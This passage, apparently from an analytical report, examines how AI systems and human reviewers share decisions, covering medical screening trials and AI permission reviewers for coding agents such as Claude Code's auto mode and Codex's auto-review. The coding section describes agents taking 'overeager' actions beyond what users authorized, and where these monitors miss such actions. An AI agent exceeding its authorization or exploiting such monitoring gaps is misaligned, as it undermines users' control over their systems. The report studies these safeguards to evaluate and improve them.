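| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, especially when the screen still showed predictions for the other two conditions. They had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

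The comparison with no AI is less reliable than the one between the two AI groups, because the cases without AI always came first. Tiredness or loss of interest could explain some of the extra missed treatments. The system also used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, whereas a system in real use would have to rely on an imperfect confidence score.

Information about prevalence can change decisions too. In an experiment by Littlefair and colleagues, three groups of radiologists read the same chest X-rays after being told different things about how common abnormalities were. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) report in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* that the radiologists' sensitivity didn't change significantly but their specificity fell. Telling reviewers that an AI has already removed the easy cases might have a similar effect, by suggesting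 that many of the remaining cases are positive. An operator who tests such a message should therefore count misses and false alarms separately, since overall accuracy can hide a shift from one to the other.

### Showing reviewers the AI's answer

When Bondi and colleagues did not tell participants that the AI had declined, seeing its answer raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs it had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified. At those rates, showing the answer improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right on more than 63% of the cases it passes on.

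The researchers chose photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, but it was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it declined. At that higher rate, showing its answer would still lower accuracy, but by about 0.7 points instead of the 1.8 found in the experiment. The experiment therefore overstates the harm for this system.

People and the AI also tended to fail on the same photographs. When participants didn't see the AI's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is about chance. Hiding the answer kept it from influencing people, but didn't help them see animals that neither they nor the AI could make out.

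In Xu and colleagues' study, showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy on the uncertain questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People also tended to choose the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. Most of the gain therefore came from people adopting the AI's correct answers, which the system already had before anyone reviewed them.

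For this reason, a high rate of agreement between reviewers and an AI can be misleading. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked a language model's decisions about information from clinical trial documents. They upheld 35 of the 40 decisions in which the model had the least confidence, and all 24 decisions chosen at random from the rest. The model's confidence score did help identify errors, but seeing the model's decisions may have raised agreement in both groups. An operator could measure that influence by having other experts judge the same items without the model's answers. The random sample is also too small to rule out an error rate of up to about 12%.

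### Paid participants and trained staff

Most of these participants had no special training and little at stake. Bondi and colleagues paid £7 for 20 to 30 minutes, and Hemmer and colleagues paid $1.50 for about ten. Xu and colleagues asked some questions that require years of study, so their 28.4% is weak evidence of how an expert would do. A trained reviewer can often order another test, look up a record or ask a colleague, and may be held responsible for a mistake. Researchers also can't learn from a short task how trust in an AI changes over months of use, or whether people lose skill at judging cases they rarely see.

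The effects of rarity are more likely to carry over. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and other participants. A test with radiologists, described in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, suggested that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that radiologists miss in screening.

Experience may still reduce the effect. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe asked novices and medical professionals to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukemia. With feedback after each image, both groups became less willing to report a blast cell when the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, but the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed much. The participants had no information about how common the cells were, whereas hospital staff usually have some idea. Other experiments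 have found that knowing targets are rare can make experts more reluctant to report them, even without feedback.

How clinicians react when an AI withholds a prediction may depend on their experience with such tools. Among the 181 clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study who had never used a clinical decision tool, the share of needed treatments they missed was 13 percentage points higher when predictions were withheld than when there was no AI. Among the 78 who had used one, it was only 2 points higher. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so familiarity with the tools may not be the cause. Each clinician saw only six cases with AI, so testing whether practice removes the problem would require following the same clinicians over time.

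## Screening trials in which AI decides how much human reading a case gets

Breast screening offers stronger evidence than laboratory studies, which follow a reviewer for a few dozen cases. In screening, trained radiologists read the scans of many thousands of women, and many of the cancers they miss are found within a few years.

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (a breast X-ray). In Germany, they work independently, and if either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Radiologists find few extra cancers for the work a second reading takes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis that put the gain at 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or about one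 for every 2,300 second readings. Both radiologists still miss some cancers. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, and 20% to 30% of these already looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram.

### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could direct second readings to the women most likely to need them. After each examination, software randomly assigned it to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, so the AI never accepted a case by itself.

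In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, or 44.3% fewer with AI. Lång and colleagues did not time the readings. The time saved would be smaller if radiologists read more slowly when they knew nobody would check their work.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

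| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading met the trial's preset standard for being *non-inferior*, meaning not unacceptably worse, because the data ruled out an increase of more than 20%. The trial did not establish a reduction, although ecancer's report presents the 12% as one.

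The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but only part of it reflects fewer missed cancers. Random allocation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. If the AI group's total had matched the control group's, its 82 interval cancers would have meant a sensitivity of about 77%, and the additional diagnoses account for the rest of the rise. Many of these may be cancers caught one screening round early, which is the purpose of screening. Others may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. In the interim analysis, radiologists found 60 cancers in the AI group that had not yet invaded surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the control group.

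### What the radiologists could see

MASAI can't show how much of its result came from triage, because the radiologists in the AI group also had the AI's help when reading. They saw its risk score for every examination. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the unmarked images and then saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They were also instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

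Lång and colleagues designed the trial this way to make use of the prevalence effects seen in laboratory studies. They expected that radiologists who knew how common cancer was at each score would raise fewer false alarms at low scores and miss fewer cancers at high ones.

The triage rule alone is unlikely to explain the extra cancers. No examination in the AI group had more scheduled readings than it would have had in the control group, and 92% had only one, which should have lowered detection slightly. But in the interim analysis, detection was 6.1 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. Differences in skill are also unlikely to explain this, because the same radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. The scores, the marks and the recall instruction probably more than made up for the lost second readings.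 An operator who copied the triage rule but hid the AI's findings might not get the same result. Separating the two effects would require a trial with four groups, using triage or double reading, each with and without the AI's findings on the screen.

The interim figures also show that radiologists found more cancers per reading in examinations with higher scores. They needed about 28 readings to find a cancer among examinations with a score of 10, 212 among those with scores of 8 or 9, and about 5,000 among those with scores of 1 to 7. At 50 readings an hour, the last figure is 100 hours of work per cancer. The low-scoring group made up 76% of examinations and contained six of the 244 cancers found. Leaving this group unread, the obvious next step, could miss more than six cancers, because the count includes only those that a single radiologist found while knowing that the score was low.

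All the readings took place at one center, with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published up to 2025, lists a randomized trial in a second health system among its priorities. A larger British trial, EDITH, has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

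### Decision referral

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed giving the AI more of the work through a method called decision referral, which uses two thresholds. The AI classifies an examination as normal if its suspicion score is below the lower threshold and as suspicious if it is above the upper one. A radiologist reads the examinations that score in between, without seeing the AI's assessment.

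The researchers simulated this on past mammograms from the German screening program. The table gives results from two sites whose images were not used to develop the AI. The researchers set the lower threshold on separate validation data so that a required share of cancers stayed above it, and the first column shows that share. The upper threshold is the same in every AI row.

| Cancers kept above the lower threshold | Examinations correctly cleared by the AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
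|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, one radiologist | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| 99% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 97% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |

The same AI did worse than the average radiologist when it read every examination alone. Its sensitivity was 84.6% and its specificity was 91.3%. It was more accurate than radiologists only on examinations where it was confident, and decision referral uses it only for those.

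The comparison is with one radiologist, but screening programs use two. The data contained only cancers that double reading had found, so two radiologists together would score 100% by definition, and the simulation can't show whether the AI would catch cancers that both had missed. Radiologists in the simulation also accepted every classification the AI made, right or wrong.

### Labels and alerts in German practice

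Vara, which funded the simulation, sells a version of this system. The PRAIM study followed its use at 12 German screening sites and analyzed data from 461,818 women (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists still read every examination. Radiologists who opened an examination in Vara's viewer saw a "normal" label if the AI classified it as normal with high confidence. If they judged an examination normal that the AI had classified as highly suspicious, an alert (the "safety net") showed them the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

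Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, so allocation was not random. Some read the examinations labelled normal in the viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the pair of radiologists and the AI's label. The finding that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on this adjustment, because the unadjusted recall rates were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. Several checks supported the adjusted results, but MASAI needed no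 such correction because its allocation was random.

PRAIM shows how radiologists respond to the AI's classifications, which the simulation had to assume. The radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Without the alerts, these cancers would have been missed unless the other radiologist flagged the case. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

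The "normal" labels may have caused radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with that label in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). The label may have led radiologists to look less carefully, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a label nor an alert. But normal scans are also quicker to read, the counts are small, and radiologists chose which viewer to use, so the difference is only weak evidence of harm.

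### Learning when clinicians do better

Decision referral sends a case to a radiologist whenever the AI is unsure, whether or not radiologists do well on such cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, which also considers how accurate clinicians have been. It learns from past cases with a known AI score, clinical decision and true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right, separately for patients with and without the disease. It passes a case to the clinicians if they did better at that score, using a number between 0 and 1 to set the relative weight of sensitivity and specificity. This resembles the rule that Jitkrittum and colleagues proved best for two models. However, CoDoC uses only the AI's score to decide who handles a case, so it treats all cases with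 the same score alike.

The main difficulty in fitting the rule is the small number of cancers. The UK data used to fit it contained 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers, so many different thresholds can fit equally well. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore smoothed the estimates across neighboring scores, which gives a single best choice and makes it less sensitive to individual cases.

They tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months:

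| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

CoDoC saved about 1.4 human readings per case when two people read the cases it passed on. The version in the last row needed 0.15 readings per case. Dvijotham and colleagues call it more accurate than double reading, although it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Their non-inferiority test allowed sensitivity to fall by up to 5 percentage points, or about 20 cancers in these data.

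CoDoC's success also depends on the AI and the clinicians making different mistakes. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. For the other two, no rule based on the AI's score could have significantly improved the results. All these tests used stored scans and recorded decisions, so they didn't allocate patients or change anyone's care. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as hypothetical.

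### Scans that no radiologist reads

A Spanish study published in March 2026 tested a procedure in which AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the study covered 31,301 women and used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. The radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower than with ordinary double reading. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, or 31 more cancers, but recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about 220 more recalls.

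Detecting 31 more cancers would not have reached the reported significance (p < 0.001) if each procedure had covered a separate group of women. The researchers therefore almost certainly applied both procedures to the same mammograms, with no random allocation. If so, women whose scans the AI cleared still had double reading, and the study did not test what happens without it. The extra cancers must have come from the third of scans that the AI did not clear, where radiologists had its help, so this study mixes triage with assistance, as MASAI did.

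The results from PRAIM were similar. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI labelled normal. Compared with the control group, reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those examinations, about 1% of those found in the AI group.

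How many cancers such a rule loses depends on the cut-off. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives the AI scores of 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 305 interval cancers, from which the effect of each cut-off follows:

| Scores cleared without a reader | Cancer-free examinations cleared | Screen-detected cancers lost | Interval cancers among the cleared scans |
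|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 1 to 5 | 58% | 1.6% | 24% |
| 1 to 7 | 73% | 2.7% | 36% |
| 1 to 9 | 91% | 7.3% | 60% |

The third column shows the additional misses. Radiologists had already missed the interval cancers in the last column, so clearing those scans would not have added to the misses. But it would remove any chance of a radiologist with better tools finding those cancers.

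AI can also select cases for further testing after people have cleared them. In Sweden's ScreenTrustMRI trial, the AI scored mammograms that radiologists had judged negative, and women with scores in the top 6.9% could join. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that the researchers then chose at random which participants received an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among participants who received MRI than among those who didn't. Randomizing after the AI's selection directly measures what MRI adds for escalated cases, but it can't show how much MRI would have helped women with lower scores.

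Other kinds of screening have gone further in removing the human reader. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a system for diabetic eye disease that was the first diagnostic AI to receive US authorization for use without a clinician's interpretation. In a trial with 900 patients, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that AI systems could settle an average of 42.3% of scans without a reader, with a sensitivity of 97.8%.

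### How the researchers set the thresholds

Before the trial, MASAI's researchers set the cut-off for a second reading at a Transpara score of 10. In studies of past scans, the same version of Transpara had scored 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening at 10, so the researchers could expect 10% to 13% of such cancers to get only one reading. In the interim analysis, 15% did. The scale should put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% scored 10, so fewer women than planned had a second reading.

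The researchers set the 20% margin for interval cancers to limit harm, taking the saved work into account. For every 1,000 women, the margin allows 0.35 extra interval cancers at the control group's rate, while the procedure saves about 920 readings. Taken literally, this allows one extra interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved, or 52 hours of a radiologist's time. A margin also depends on how many women a trial can recruit, so this ratio is not a considered judgment of how much saved work justifies an extra cancer. But an operator who wants to use the threshold formula has to make that judgment and express it as a number.

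Vara set PRAIM's thresholds on past German examinations so that about 60% would be labelled "normal" and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. In use, the shares were 56.7% and 1.5%. These shares show that the workload was about as planned, but they don't measure missed cancers. Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among the examinations labelled normal, 1.6% of all cancers detected. Counting interval cancers will require longer follow-up. Vara also updated the AI models three times during the study, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* shows that a new version can change the scores that cancers receive.

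Reading a random sample of cleared scans, the usual check on accepted cases, works poorly when cancer is this rare. At the cancer rate MASAI's radiologists found among scans scored 1 to 7, reading 5,000 scans would find about one cancer. A screening program can instead follow every woman whose scan the AI cleared and count the interval cancers, but this takes about two years. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes the Spanish researchers as calling for automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before any program adopts their procedure.

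## Records from coding assistants that ask an AI reviewer before the user

Coding assistants rarely issue dangerous commands, so a person who checks every command has to read many harmless ones to find one that matters. Claude Code users used to do this checking themselves and could face hundreds of permission prompts a day. Over time, people stop paying close attention to such prompts, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each put an AI reviewer between the assistant and the user.

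### How the AI reviewers work

Claude Code's reviewer is part of *auto mode*, now the starting mode for new terminal sessions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the current documentation, describe how it handles an action:

1. Rules settle most actions. The user's own rules can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Claude can also read files and edit those in the project folder without a check.
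2. A classifier, which is a separate Claude model, checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the verdict is to block, the same model examines the same material again and reasons before it answers.
4. If the second verdict is also to block, the action doesn't run, and Claude looks for a safer way to continue.
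5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again.

The user has a different role here than the person at the top of a cascade. When the classifier flags a single action, it blocks the action without asking the user, who sees only a notification and can approve a retry. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who had built the more usual arrangement, in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. He dropped it when auto mode came out. Users can still force a prompt by writing a rule, and an engineer at the company Garner Health stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people.

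The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations or the output of the commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude couldn't use them to persuade the classifier to approve a command. An advisor similarly does better when it doesn't see the agent's answer. But the classifier also misses useful facts. If a user writes "cancel my job" and Claude looks up a job number and cancels it, the classifier can't determine whose job it was.

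OpenAI's Codex runs in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files a program can change and whether it can reach the network. Actions inside the sandbox need no review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow actions outside it. The reviewer sees command output and can look things up itself. After a denial, Codex has to find a safer approach or ask the user. The system interrupts Codex after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry and may deny it again.

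### What the second pass gains and loses

Anthropic tested Claude Code's two passes on real actions from its employees' sessions. It used a set of 10,000 ordinary actions and a set of 52 "overeager" ones, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

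Auto mode blocks an action only if both passes flag it, and the second pass never sees what the first one cleared. It can release a harmless action that the first pass flagged, but it can't catch a dangerous one that the first pass let through. False alarms can therefore only fall, and misses can only rise:

final miss rate = first-pass miss rate + share flagged × share of those released.

In Anthropic's figures, the first pass missed 6.6% of dangerous actions, and the second pass released 11% of the dangerous actions it rechecked. The combined miss rate was therefore 6.6% + 93.4% × 11% = 17%. The second pass also released about 95% of the harmless actions it rechecked. Catching the first pass's misses would require rechecking the actions it cleared, which are more than 90% of all actions, and would add false alarms.

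Whether the second pass is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second pass prevents about 810 wrong blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. It is therefore worthwhile if a miss does less harm than about 780 wrong blocks. After a wrong block, Claude usually only has to retry. If a retry costs ten cents, the break-even cost of a miss is $78, and an operator who could lose more than that might do better with the first pass alone. But the first pass alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, so a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would again see the prompts that auto mode was supposed to replace. With both passes, the rate is 0.4%, and a session would reach the limit after about 5,000 harmless actions.

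The 17% corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, and with a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee denied or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

### Misses that a stronger model would not fix

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

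*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness independently. It used 128 tasks from the benchmark in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which deliberately leaves the limits of requests unclear. One request is to delete old experiment files, without stating whose files the agent may delete. An action counted as out of scope if it touched anything the benchmark's answer key did not permit.

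| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved | 13 of 24 | 78 of 84 |
| Permitted actions blocked | 19 of 52 | 12 of 116 |

Neither reviewer blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The figures don't show which reviewer is better, because each judged only its own agent's actions.

The reviewers mostly lacked the information they needed. Yang and colleagues also tested a third assistant, Qwen Code. Across all three, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the command output. When the researchers sent Codex's requests to a stronger model, it approved 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. When they added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the reviewers' miss rate on the same recorded actions fell to 8% for Claude Code and 20% to 26% for Codex, and both reviewers blocked fewer permitted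 actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

These miss rates are much higher than Anthropic's 17% because the benchmark consists of ambiguous requests, so they are a poor guide to ordinary work. But they show that escalating to a stronger model helps little when only the user can say what is allowed.

Some of Codex's remaining misses instead occurred because its reviewer rates how much harm an action could do as well as how clearly the user authorized it. In one run with the scope stated, the reviewer gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorization. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effects were small or reversible. Weighing an action by its likely damage makes sense under the threshold formula, but it also lets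 the agent do minor things the user has ruled out.

### What a 97% approval rate means

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people approve individual commands by reflex.

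The approval rate alone can't show this. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of prompts. Plans also differ from permissions in ways unrelated to attention. A plan combines many choices, and the user may dislike any of them. If a plan contained 16 decisions and users objected to each 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans, even if they read plans no more carefully than single commands. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to revise it, since the "No, keep planning" button lets the user tell Claude what to change.

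Plans are also easier to judge than permission prompts, because a plan describes in words what Claude intends to do, while a prompt shows a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information. The command "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval.

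Many users turn off some or all of the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python". Without an AI reviewer, commands would therefore often run with no review.

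### The test with 1,053 paid coders

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands.

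The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

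People caught 15% of the commands that auto mode also caught, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. Adding a person as a second check on every command would therefore have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people's errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the misses and raised detection to 90.5%. The overlap in errors is unlikely to be chance, and errors often overlap between models too, but here the overlap accounts for only about ten missed commands. The larger problem is that people caught few commands of either kind. A reviewer who caught 90% of what auto mode missed would have raised detection to 98.9%.

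Letting people overrule the classifier's blocks could be much worse. If users overruled it as often as these testers approved the same commands, only 137 of the 1,053 commands (13%) would be stopped. Like the classifier's second pass, a person who reviews only flagged commands can release them but can't catch any that the classifier missed. Users would probably take more care than the testers did if they knew the classifier had flagged a command, but the experiment didn't test that.

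### How far the result carries over

The testers had less reason for caution than people at work. They had no code of their own at risk, and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment would do lasting damage. A developer might be more careful with a command that would delete the company's database. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and an overeager action on a real project should be harder to catch because it often looks like a sensible next step.

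Anthropic doesn't report how often either side refused a safe command in the test, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. It also doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If auto mode's 116 misses came from a handful of commands, the overlap is less certain than the counts suggest. Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that won, but modest design flaws couldn't explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

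The software developer Simon Willison points out that even at 89%, auto mode lets 11% of such commands through. In its March account, Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

People did much better in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who don't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of those seven. In another group, an AI reviewer handled eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to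 the person, including all seven that overstepped. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

The AI reviewer in that experiment missed nothing, so a person had approved every action that got through. Shortening the list from 18 prompts to ten did not visibly improve people's judgment. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only 39.6%, mostly because they chose "ask me" for four out of five rules and then approved two thirds of the prompts.

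People probably blocked far more in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's because more than a third of the prompts were for unwanted actions, each prompt described its action in plain language, and the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, most participants who saw a prompt to let the assistant call the airport and confirm a flight approved it. Nobody had asked for the call, but they may have been happy for the assistant to make it.

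### More prompts, less attention

In Anthropic's test, people caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's detection rate didn't change. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous commands was random. If it wasn't, people who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, in which case the drop would overstate the effect of fatigue.

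*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period in real work. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. They hadn't simply become more lenient in general, because their approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. The agents' proposed changes hadn't become smaller either. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' work was usually good, which would justify some of the change. The study can't show how many errors they let through.

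*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking users about more actions can make a system less safe if each request reduces their attention. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of when this happens. Suppose users catch 5% of the dangerous commands they are shown when the system asks about everything, and 17% when it asks rarely. Asking rarely then catches more dangerous commands overall if the shorter list includes more than about 29% of them, which even a mediocre filter could achieve. Both systems would still miss most dangerous commands if they relied on the user alone, so the case for asking less is strongest when something else blocks the commands that the user doesn't see.

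Users can also supervise an agent without approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from answering permission prompts to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which tests of those prompts don't measure.

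### Records from daily use

OpenAI reports that Codex sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with the AI reviewer than with manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| AI reviewer approved | 713 |
| AI reviewer denied, Codex found another way | 4 |
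| AI reviewer denied, Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Three of the 720 actions outside the sandbox interrupted someone when the AI reviewer was used, whereas all of them would have under manual approval. Anthropic's equivalent figure is that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Vorwerck reports that the payroll company Gusto found at least one denial in about 10% of its Claude Code sessions.

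These figures measure workload and don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In a larger sample from March 2026, OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. This shows that the reviewer rarely refuses what people accept, which is weak evidence of safety if people accept almost anything.

OpenAI also tested the reviewer on artificial examples of overeager behavior, and it caught 90.3%. If it did equally well in daily use and all seven denials in the sample were correct, it would have approved fewer than one dangerous request. If it caught only 7%, as Codex's reviewer did on Yang and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, the same seven denials would imply about 90 unauthorized actions among the 713. The true number is probably much closer to the lower estimate, since few everyday requests are as ambiguous as the benchmark's, but only checking the approved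 actions could establish it.

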